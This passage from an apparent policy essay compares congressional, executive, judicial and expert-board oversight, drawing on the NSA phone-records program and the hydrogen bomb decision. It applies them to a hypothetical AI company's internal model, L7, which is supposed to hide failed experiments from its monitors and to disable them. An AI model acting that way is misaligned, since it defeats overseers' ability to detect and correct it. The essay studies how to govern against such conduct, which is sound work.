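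Yoo's successors were tougher. In March 2004 James Comey, then the acting attorney general, refused to approve part of the program, and he and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. Bush then stopped the bulk collection of internet data. *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*, a statement from Speaker Pelosi's office on the inspectors general's findings, quotes Comey's view that the earlier legal analysis had meant "ignoring an act of Congress." Bush could have dismissed any of these officials, so even people without job protection can sometimes restrain a president. But the NSA kept collecting phone records, and within months it had the FISA court's permission to collect internet data again.

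The administration also told the FISA court's presiding judge and a few members of Congress about the program. Senator Rockefeller's handwritten 2003 protest was about another part of the program.

The phone companies did more than any overseer to bring the phone records before a court. They began to worry about their legal position after the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005. *USA Today* was already investigating the phone records. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the government then sought a court order compelling the companies to help. It chose to seek the order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations.

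In those months Congress was debating whether to renew Section 215. Because the program was secret, nobody mentioned in public that the government planned to base it on this law. In March 2006 Congress tightened the section by requiring the FBI to show that the records it wanted were "relevant" to an investigation. Two months later the government asked the FISA court to treat nearly all phone records as relevant.

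### The FISA court and the failures of 2009

Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request on May 24, 2006, in a ten-page order that did not explain his legal reasoning. The government had argued that all the records were relevant because its analysts could find terrorists' calls only by searching everybody's. Its memorandum did not mention a privacy law that bars phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which do not include a Section 215 order. The government told the court about this problem only in late 2008, and no opposing lawyer was there to raise it earlier.

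Howard's order did restrict how the NSA could use the records. Analysts could search for a number only if they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was connected to particular terrorist groups. They could then look at the number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one more round of contacts after that. If every number had 50 new contacts, a single search would reach more than 125,000 numbers. The court renewed its approval about every 90 days.

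In January 2009, Justice Department officials learned at an NSA briefing that an automated system was breaking the main rule. Every day since the court's first order, the NSA had compared the new phone records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts. By then the list held 17,835 numbers, and only 1,935 of them had passed the suspicion test. The NSA had repeatedly told the court that all the foreign numbers on the list had passed.

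The NSA said that some of its staff thought the rule covered only "archived" records, not those still arriving. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading of the court's orders "strains credulity." The NSA also admitted that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. Separately, over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records without knowing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked for suspicion.

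On March 2, 2009, Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the program's privacy rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively" (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). He still let the collection continue, partly because the government had repeatedly told the court that it was vital to national security. For the next six months, analysts needed the court's permission for each number they searched, unless somebody's life was in immediate danger.

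Walton also asked whether the program was worth having. The government had so far cited 275 reports to the FBI and three preliminary investigations that came from them, and he was not impressed. In August the government answered with sworn statements from the heads of the NSA, which ran the program, and the FBI, which used its results. In September Walton let the NSA approve its own searches again, under more detailed rules.

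Walton's life tenure may have helped him write bluntly about a powerful agency and restrict a counterterrorism program. But he learned of the violations only because the government reported them, more than two and a half years after they began. Nobody independent of the agencies tested their claim that the program was vital.

### What members of Congress could read

Three days after Walton's order, the Justice Department sent several of the court's opinions on the violations to the chairmen of the intelligence and judiciary committees, according to a list of declassified documents on the privacy site PogoWasRight. The committees therefore had evidence of serious failures four years before the public learned of the program.

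Other members had much less information. Before Congress voted on extending Section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011, the administration prepared a short briefing paper that members could read in a secure room. They could not copy it or take their notes away. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the paper contained no legal analysis and did not indicate the full scope of the violations. The paper also left out that one search could give access to the calling records of thousands of numbers.

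The Senate intelligence committee offered the paper to all senators both times, but the House committee offered it to all representatives only the first time. The 2010 election had since brought more than 90 new members into the House, who therefore had less information than their longer-serving colleagues. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved bills to tighten Section 215 in 2009 and 2011, and its House counterpart approved one in 2009, but Congress extended the law unchanged both times.

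Some members did try to warn the public. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Senator Mark Udall, also on the committee, gave a similar warning, but neither could explain what the interpretation was. In March 2013 Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false but did not reveal the secret.

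Private pressure from legislators seems to have helped end the collection of internet data. Wyden and Udall later said they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that the collection was useful, and that the officials could not provide it. The NSA let the court's permission lapse that year after concluding the program had limited value. Determined legislators can therefore help end a secret program without a leak, at least when the agency comes to agree with them.

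### What changed after the leak

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published the first article based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The PCLOB had barely started work, and its chair, David Medine, had taken office a week earlier. The other members had chosen a different surveillance law as an early priority. A week after the article, thirteen senators asked the board to investigate.

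In its report of January 23, 2014, the board recommended by three votes to two that the government end the program. The majority, Medine, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald, concluded that Section 215 had never authorized it. The law covered records relevant to a particular investigation, but the NSA was collecting nearly everyone's records in case they became useful. The law also let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records, and it did not let the government demand records that a company had not yet created.

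The majority also examined whether the program worked and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had "made a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Brand argued that the database was valuable mainly because analysts could search it at once if another large plot emerged, so it could not be judged on past results alone. Cook thought it useful to learn quickly that a foreign plot had no American connection, because investigators could then look elsewhere. Both pointed out that the government had reported the 2009 violations itself and fixed them under the court's supervision, years before the leak. They still supported some immediate restrictions,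 such as limiting searches to two steps.

The dissenters were right that secret oversight had corrected serious NSA violations of the court's rules, but the board's majority was asking whether Congress had ever permitted the program. The FISA court did not explain its answer to that question until August 2013, after the leak and seven years after its first order.

President Obama announced his own changes six days before the board's report. FCW's *Review board to Obama* (2014) notes that the board's majority went further than Obama, who had not ended the collection. Three weeks after the report, senators held a public hearing on the board's findings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2014).

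The leak also made it possible to challenge the program in an ordinary court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to monitor them. The order that Snowden leaked named a Verizon company, and the American Civil Liberties Union was one of its customers. The group sued within a week of the leak. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled unanimously in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The judges declined to halt the program immediately because Congress was already debating the law.

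That June, Congress enacted the USA Freedom Act, which passed the House by 338 to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32. It banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The government could get the records of particular numbers with a court order. The NSA stopped the bulk collection in November. In a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one member contrasted the reactions to the 2013 leak and to this successor program. Unlike the old program, which rested on a secretly approved reading of the law, the successor rested on a law that Congress had debated and passed in public.

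| Body | What it knew before the leak | What it did before the leak | What it did afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive lawyers | A few knew of the program from 2001 | Approved it with weak legal analysis, took it to the FISA court in 2006, reported violations from 2008 | Defended it in court and published their legal argument |
| Congressional committees | A few members knew early, and the intelligence and judiciary committees had details of the violations from 2009 | The judiciary committees approved bills to tighten Section 215, but Congress extended it unchanged in 2010 and 2011 | Held public hearings before Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
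| FISA court | Its presiding judge knew early, and it ruled on the phone records from 2006 | Kept renewing the program but controlled searches for six months in 2009 | Published its reasoning and renewed the program again |
| PCLOB | It had no working members from 2008 until August 2012 | Published nothing on the program | Told the government to end it in January 2014 |

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

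The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, then had to consider an all-out effort to develop the "Super," or hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. It asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists and engineers appointed by the president. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired the committee.

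Eight of the panel's nine members met on October 29 and 30. They gave the project a better than even chance of producing a bomb within five years, but none wanted an all-out effort. In the General Advisory Committee (1949) report, six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb "should never be produced." They thought a weapon with no upper limit on its power could become "a weapon of genocide," and that the existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built one. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also called the bomb evil, but they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe, but he had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that, with regret, he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

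The five commissioners were divided. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, the chairman, Lilienthal (1949), told President Truman that he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted Truman to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control and, if that failed and the military agreed, to go ahead. Smyth argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than an all-out program. Dean answered that giving up the bomb could leave the Soviets with a monopoly. Lilienthal sent Truman the competing arguments along with the panel's report, so the president could see where his advisers disagreed.

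The strongest pressure to build the bomb came from Congress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had unusual access and was enthusiastic about nuclear technology, sent a subcommittee to the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos. The members returned wanting an immediate program with the highest priority. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, planned a special closed meeting of the full committee within weeks.

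All five commissioners told Truman that public discussion was necessary and desirable, and that he should start it himself by stating the essential facts. They thought a general discussion would reveal no secrets, because the Russians already knew the ideas behind the bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had attended the secret 1946 conference on the Super, according to the Nuclear Museum. American voters knew less about the project than the Soviet government did, and first heard of it when Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, let slip a mention of a superbomb during a television debate that November.

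Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. They met with him on January 31, 1950, for about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build such a bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. He announced the decision that day.

Voters therefore knew whom to hold responsible, but they could not read the panel's objections until the government declassified them in the 1970s. No court took part, because nobody had brought a legal claim and no law set a standard for judges to apply in deciding whether the country should develop a weapon.

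The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviets tested one of comparable design three years later. York, who had been the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers Truman overruled had been basically correct. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Truman's decision may have been right even if he made it too quickly.

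In 1954 the commission, by then under Strauss, refused to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although the final decision relied on his character and associations. Smyth cast the only dissenting vote. Experts who need a clearance to do their work can lose their influence without being dismissed. An AI law that protected board members from dismissal would have the same weakness if the White House could still take away their access to secret information.

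### Secrecy, weak powers or shared beliefs?

Critics of secret oversight can point to the phone-records case. The committees and the court knew about the 2009 violations for four years, and the program continued. Within two years of the leak, an expert board and an appeals court had rejected it and Congress had replaced it. The program had hardly changed since late 2009, so publicity is the most likely reason for the different outcome.

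Secrecy doesn't fully explain how the judges and advisers acted. Two FISA court judges published opinions upholding the program in August and October 2013, knowing the public would read them. At the end of that year another federal judge, William Pauley, upheld it after hearing both sides. In the hydrogen bomb case, secrecy did not stop the advisers from objecting. It may have helped them speak frankly, since few scientists would have wanted to call an American weapon genocidal in public a month after learning of the Soviet bomb.

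A lack of power is a less convincing explanation. The FISA court could have refused any renewal, Congress could have let Section 215 expire, and Truman could have declined to build the hydrogen bomb. The strongest objections came from the PCLOB and the General Advisory Committee, which could only give advice. It may be easier to object when someone else makes the decision. A judge who ended the phone program would have faced much of the blame for the next attack, while a board member who recommended ending it could leave the final choice to the president.

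However, the FISA court lacked an important power, since it had no inspectors who could have gone into the NSA and found the alert list in 2006.

The best explanation for why powerful overseers left the program alone is that they believed it was necessary. Walton relied on the government's word that the collection was vital, and the briefing paper for Congress described it as an essential tool. Cook counted at least fifteen federal judges who had approved the program, but nearly all had heard only the government's side, so their agreement was weaker evidence than fifteen separate investigations would have been.

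The belief may also have been reasonable at first. In 2001 nobody knew how many more attacks were coming, and testing a new program takes time. The belief became harder to defend as years passed without clear results. Brand and Cook, who wanted to keep the program, also wanted officials to reassess such programs regularly. Brand suggested formal reviews at fixed intervals, with the PCLOB taking part and the intelligence and judiciary committees receiving the results. An AI law could require similar reviews of any claim that an internal model is too valuable to pause.

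The hydrogen bomb fits this explanation less well, because the people who knew the secret facts disagreed sharply. Most of the technical advisers thought the country could safely wait. The elected politicians were more afraid of falling behind the Soviets, and their view prevailed. Elected overseers are not always more cautious, and replacing them may not help if voters share their fears.

The two programs give some support to both sides of the dispute over accountability. Experts with no power to decide were the most willing to say that a popular program was unnecessary or wrong. But their advice changed policy only when elected officials took it up. Congress acted on the PCLOB's advice in 2015, while Truman did not follow the hydrogen bomb panel's in 1950. Voters could follow the PCLOB's argument because the board had published it, but the hydrogen bomb panel's reasons stayed classified.

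Two cases can't show how often secret oversight works. The public knows about the phone program because Snowden exposed it, and about the hydrogen bomb debate because the government eventually opened its files. If a committee or a judge has prevented a worse program, the evidence may still be secret. The internet data collection was nearly such a case, and the public learned only after the leak that it had ended.

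### What government programs cannot show about companies

The NSA had legal duties to report to the FISA court and to Congress, and its staff and the Justice Department disclosed violations, though late. An AI company has no such general duty. It could also lose customers or investors by admitting that its staff had misunderstood their own system. The dissenters' best evidence that secret oversight worked was the government's reports of its own mistakes, which may therefore have no equivalent in a private laboratory.

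The phone companies had records that the government wanted, and their legal worries pushed the program toward a court. An AI company using its own model doesn't need outside help in the same way. It may rent computers from another firm, but that firm usually has no reason to ask what the model is doing.

Section 215 had an expiry date, so members of Congress had to vote to keep it, and the 2015 deadline helped to force a decision. But a company needs no special permission to use its own models, so that work continues if Congress does nothing. Congress could set a similar deadline by making any permission for a high-risk internal use expire after a year or two.

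Truman was also deciding for the whole country. If he had refused to build the hydrogen bomb, no other American could have built one. If an AI company stops a project, a domestic rival may continue it, so an overseer who persuades only one company may achieve little. The choice in 1950 also came at a definite moment, before most of the work and money had gone into the bomb, whereas internal AI models often grow out of work already under way.

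Company secrets may be easier to expose than government ones, because the legal penalties for leaking them are usually lighter. Employees can also move to a competitor or resign in protest. A company's overseers might therefore hear from insiders sooner than the NSA's overseers did, especially if the law protected employees who warned them of a danger.

Official secrecy and companies' trade secrecy are becoming harder to separate as agencies buy more AI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the digital-rights group EFF, told a House subcommittee that government use of private AI could combine the two. Guariglia added that too much classification and overly broad protection for vendors' commercial information both obstruct Congress. If an intelligence agency hired a company to develop a model under a classified contract, an overseer could need the agency's permission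 to learn what the model was for and the company's permission to learn how it worked.

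## Competence and speed: one internal AI system put before each overseer

An accountable, independent overseer can still fail to catch a danger in time, either because nobody on its staff understands the system or because it answers after the company has gone ahead. One way to compare the candidates is to give each the same file and count the days it takes to answer.

### An invented case

Larkfield is a hypothetical AI company. On day 0, it notifies its overseer that it wants to use L7, a new model it doesn't plan to release, to run most of its AI research. L7 would choose experiments, write the code and launch training runs without human approval. Twelve employees would read its weekly summaries.

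Larkfield claims in a 200-page safety file that L7 can't evade the software that monitors it. Its staff tested this, but later retrained L7 on long research projects and never repeated the test. The file gives the date of the test but leaves out the retraining. An overseer could find the gap by asking which version Larkfield tested, comparing the file with the company's logs, or running the test again.

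No American overseer has a clear right to examine such a file today, so suppose that Congress has granted that right to each body in turn. The deadlines below come from the rules and records of real overseers.

### How quickly a review goes out of date

A simple measure of speed is the length of a review divided by the time between successive models. If the result is above 1, a newer model exists before the reviewers finish with the old one.

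Outsiders can usually count only public releases. Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison lists as Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon. They came out roughly 16 days apart, so a 30-day review would span about two releases (30 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.9). Earlier in the year, Google released four of its Flash models in 106 days, according to Fortune (2026). Those were about 35 days apart, so the same review would span about one release (30 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.9).

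Public releases are only a proxy for progress inside a company. Some releases add little. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models, found only a small gain from Carbon to Neon. A company can also make progress without releasing anything. Google expected to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June and still hadn't by early September, but its researchers presumably kept working.

The evaluator METR got a much closer look for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

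METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and a comparison that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

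Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. If METR's central estimate is right, as much progress now happens during a 30-day review as happened during a 57-day review before October 2025.

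In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), a study METR published on November 24, Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, or seven times as fast.

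That jump may not last. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then caught up all at once. Broader capability indexes show no matching break, and researchers at METR suggest this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss figures are therefore weaker evidence than METR's work at Anthropic that overall progress has sped up, but they show how much an internal trend can change within a year.

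### Larkfield before a congressional committee

The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees of sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. Under a similar rule, a committee would have Larkfield's file in a secure room by day 2, and cleared staff would read it first. Senate committees must normally announce a hearing a week ahead, so members could question Larkfield's executives by about day 10.

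A staff member might well ask which version of L7 the company tested, and an honest answer would reveal the gap. But if Larkfield answered vaguely, the committee would have to borrow engineers from another body to run the test. This would be even harder under the rules for the most restricted covert actions, because only the Gang of Eight would hear about L7 at first, and the president would have 180 days to inform the other committee members or justify the restriction again.

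The committee couldn't forbid Larkfield to use L7. Congress gets 30 days' notice of most large arms sales and can block one by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. Under a similar rule, L7 would almost certainly start work on day 30, when it could otherwise start on day 1. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

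A committee could subpoena redacted evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give members the full version of METR's report. But if Larkfield fought a subpoena for as long as Backpage did, the committee would wait about ten months.

### Larkfield before an executive agency

The 30-day period in the June 2026 executive order would never begin, because Larkfield doesn't plan to share L7. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises developers to consider this period when planning product releases. Larkfield could still submit L7 voluntarily, but the government's classified benchmark would test only L7's hacking skills.

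If a law instead started the 30 days on day 0 and gave the job to the Commerce Department's small AI testing center, the center's engineers could have access to L7 by day 3. The METR researcher who attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring found new weaknesses in three weeks, so the center could repeat Larkfield's test by about day 24. It would then know how the retrained model behaved, even if nobody at Larkfield mentioned the retraining.

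The center would soon run short of staff. METR's review at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of staff time, so doing the same work in 30 days would take six or seven people. Six such reviews at once would occupy nearly all of the roughly forty employees the center's budget could support.

If Congress also gave the Commerce secretary the powers in the draft SAFE AI Act, the secretary could refuse permission on day 30, or halt L7 earlier with an emergency order. The secretary could also overrule the engineers for political reasons. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal uses of AI, but under a "well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary and secretive decisions. The AI forecaster Lifland doubts, in his reply *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring risk is so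 immature. He still supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to trust each company to judge itself.

### Larkfield before a court

Congress gave the FISA court 30 days to decide on the government's rules after receiving them for the yearly review of Section 702. On the same schedule, a judge would decide about L7 by day 30. A staff lawyer would read the file first and might notice that the monitoring test was several weeks old. The court would need a technical examiner with access to the model to find out whether that mattered. The judge could then refuse permission or attach conditions, and Larkfield would have to obey.

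The court could also extend the deadline. In September 2016 the government submitted its Section 702 rules for the coming year, and a month later it admitted that NSA analysts had been running forbidden searches for information about Americans. The court gave itself more time and ruled in April 2017, seven months after the submission. By then the NSA had agreed to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. The delay led to a better program, but the old approval stayed in force until the court ruled.

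A law on AI would have to settle what happens during such a delay. If Larkfield had to keep using its previous model, L6, it would have good reason to answer the judge's questions quickly. If it could start using L7 once the 30 days ran out, it would benefit from a slow case.

FISA also lets the attorney general approve surveillance immediately in an emergency, but requires an application to the court within seven days. Congress could protect AI companies from unjustified halts by setting the same deadline. If inspectors found on day 40 that L7 was disabling its monitors, an agency could stop the work that day and would have until day 47 to justify the order to a judge.

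### Larkfield before an expert board

A board with members who had trained large models would probably understand the file best. Retraining can change how a model behaves, so an experienced engineer would probably ask in the first week what staff had done to L7 since the test. The board could send Larkfield written advice by day 30, much as the PCLOB advises agencies on programs they are still planning, but Larkfield would be free to ignore it.

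The PCLOB's published reports have taken far longer. Its report on the phone-records program came about seven months after senators asked for it. For its second report on Section 702, the board asked for public comments in September 2022 and published the report a year later. At the faster pace, a report on Larkfield would appear around day 220.

METR's reviewers have been faster, but still too slow to affect the first decision to use a model. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. It agreed with the company that the models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days later. A late finding can still improve the next assessment, and a board that examined a year of Larkfield's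 logs could tell whether the untested retraining was an isolated accident or a regular practice.

### Larkfield before several bodies

If oversight were divided, Larkfield would send one notice on day 0 to an agency, a court, a committee and a board. The agency's engineers would test L7 and give the judge their findings by day 21. The judge would hear from Larkfield and a public advocate the following week, and rule by day 30.

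Suppose the engineers found that the retrained L7 sometimes hid failed experiments from its monitors. The judge could let L7 choose experiments and write code, but require a person to approve every training run until Larkfield fixed the problem and passed a new test. The committee would get the ruling and the engineers' findings by day 32. The board would check Larkfield's logs during the year and publish what it could.

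The judge's review depends on the engineers' evidence. If the agency sent nobody, or its leaders softened the findings, the judge would have only Larkfield's file and the advocate's questions. In that case, the law could let the advocate bring in evaluators from outside government and let the judge extend the deadline once.

The table compares the real deadlines and durations with Google's two release intervals.

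| Review | Length in days | Divided by 16 | Divided by 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA court application after emergency surveillance | 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Government access under the June order, or a yearly Section 702 ruling | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| METR's work at Anthropic | 78 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Wait before all intelligence committee members must hear, or get a new explanation | 180 | 11 | 5 |
| The delayed Section 702 ruling of 2017 | 212 | 13 | 6 |
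| PCLOB's phone-records report | About 220 | 14 | 6 |
| PCLOB's second Section 702 report | About 370 | 23 | 11 |

A low ratio doesn't help much if the reviewers don't test anything. A rushed judge could approve L7 in a week without learning about the retraining. Some slow reviews are still useful, because a finding about how a company runs its tests also applies to later models.

### Ways to shorten the wait

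Standing technical staff would save the most time at the start. An engineer who already worked at Larkfield's offices would have known about the retraining on day 0. On March 12, METR (2026) posted its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk dated 29 days earlier. A resident team could presumably work faster, because it would not have to learn how the company operates for each review.

More staff can't remove every doubt, though. METR found that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and the company's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. The law must therefore still specify whether a model may run while experts disagree.

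An overseer could also save time by approving a whole research plan instead of each model. The plan would list what Larkfield's models may do, how much computing power they may use and which tests staff must repeat after any retraining. New models could then start work within those limits without a new ruling. Dutch intelligence law now partly follows this approach for hacking operations. A judge who spent 30 days on a yearly plan could cover about 23 models at Google's recent pace. In Larkfield's case, a rule about repeating tests would have prevented the gap.

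It is hard to decide when a model has outgrown the plan. A limit based on capability needs a reliable measurement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Pretraining loss isn't enough either, because it ignores the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). New permissions are a better trigger for a new ruling because the company's logs record them. If Larkfield wanted L7 to change its own monitoring software, it would need one regardless of L7's benchmark scores.

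An automatic pause would keep L7 from starting until the review was over. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes something close to this in its principles for a law. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

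Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days badly inadequate. A 14-day wait would cover less than half of a 30-day review.

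Even a long wait may slow research less than it seems. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait for every new model would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months in total, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use. Lifland's group, which built the forecasting model, expects a delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and both articles present the small effect as a weakness of the proposal. For an overseer, the small effect is partly good news, since Larkfield could keep working with L6 while engineers tested L7.

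A fixed waiting period can end before reviewers finish, but an open-ended one lets a slow or hostile reviewer block a company indefinitely. Merger law offers a compromise. If officials ask for more documents during the first 30 days, the wait normally continues until 30 days after the companies supply them, so the sooner they respond, the sooner it ends.

AI tools could help reviewers with the reading. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyze data. A model could compare Larkfield's 200 pages with millions of lines of logs and flag the retraining within hours. But reviewers shouldn't rely on L7 to examine itself, or on a closely related model that might share its flaws. They also can't send Larkfield's secrets to a rival's servers. An overseer would probably need to run another developer's model on its own secure computers and have engineers check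 a sample of the results by hand.

### The four tests side by side

The ratings below assume that Congress gives each body the right to examine internal models, but that each body's staff, rules and exposure to politics stay close to those of the real body it is based on. The divided arrangement is the one in Larkfield's case.

| | Democratic accountability | Technical competence | Independence | Speed |
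|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Strong: voters can replace members, though secrecy hides much of their work | Weak: few staff could test a model themselves | Medium: a president can't dismiss members, but party loyalty and lobbying influence them | Weak: they can read a notice within days, but need a new law to stop anything |
| Executive agencies | Medium: the president answers to voters, who may never see the test results | Medium: they have engineers and laboratories, but too few people for many reviews at once | Weak: the president can dismiss their leaders, and the government wants to use the models | Strong: they could test a model and decide within 30 days |
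| Court modeled on the FISA court | Weak: voters can't replace judges or read most rulings | Weak: judges would depend on a technical examiner | Strong: judges have life tenure | Medium: the deadline is 30 days, but a hard case took seven months |
| Board modeled on the PCLOB | Medium: the Senate confirms members and the board publishes reports, but voters can't remove anyone | Medium: the law can reserve seats for engineers, but most members work part-time | Weak: a president can end its work by dismissing members | Weak: published reports have taken seven months or more |
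| Divided arrangement | Medium: a committee sees every ruling, but voters may not know which body to blame | Strong: engineers test the model before the judge rules | Medium: a judge decides, but a president could still influence the agency's evidence | Medium: the bodies can finish by day 30 only if they work at the same time |
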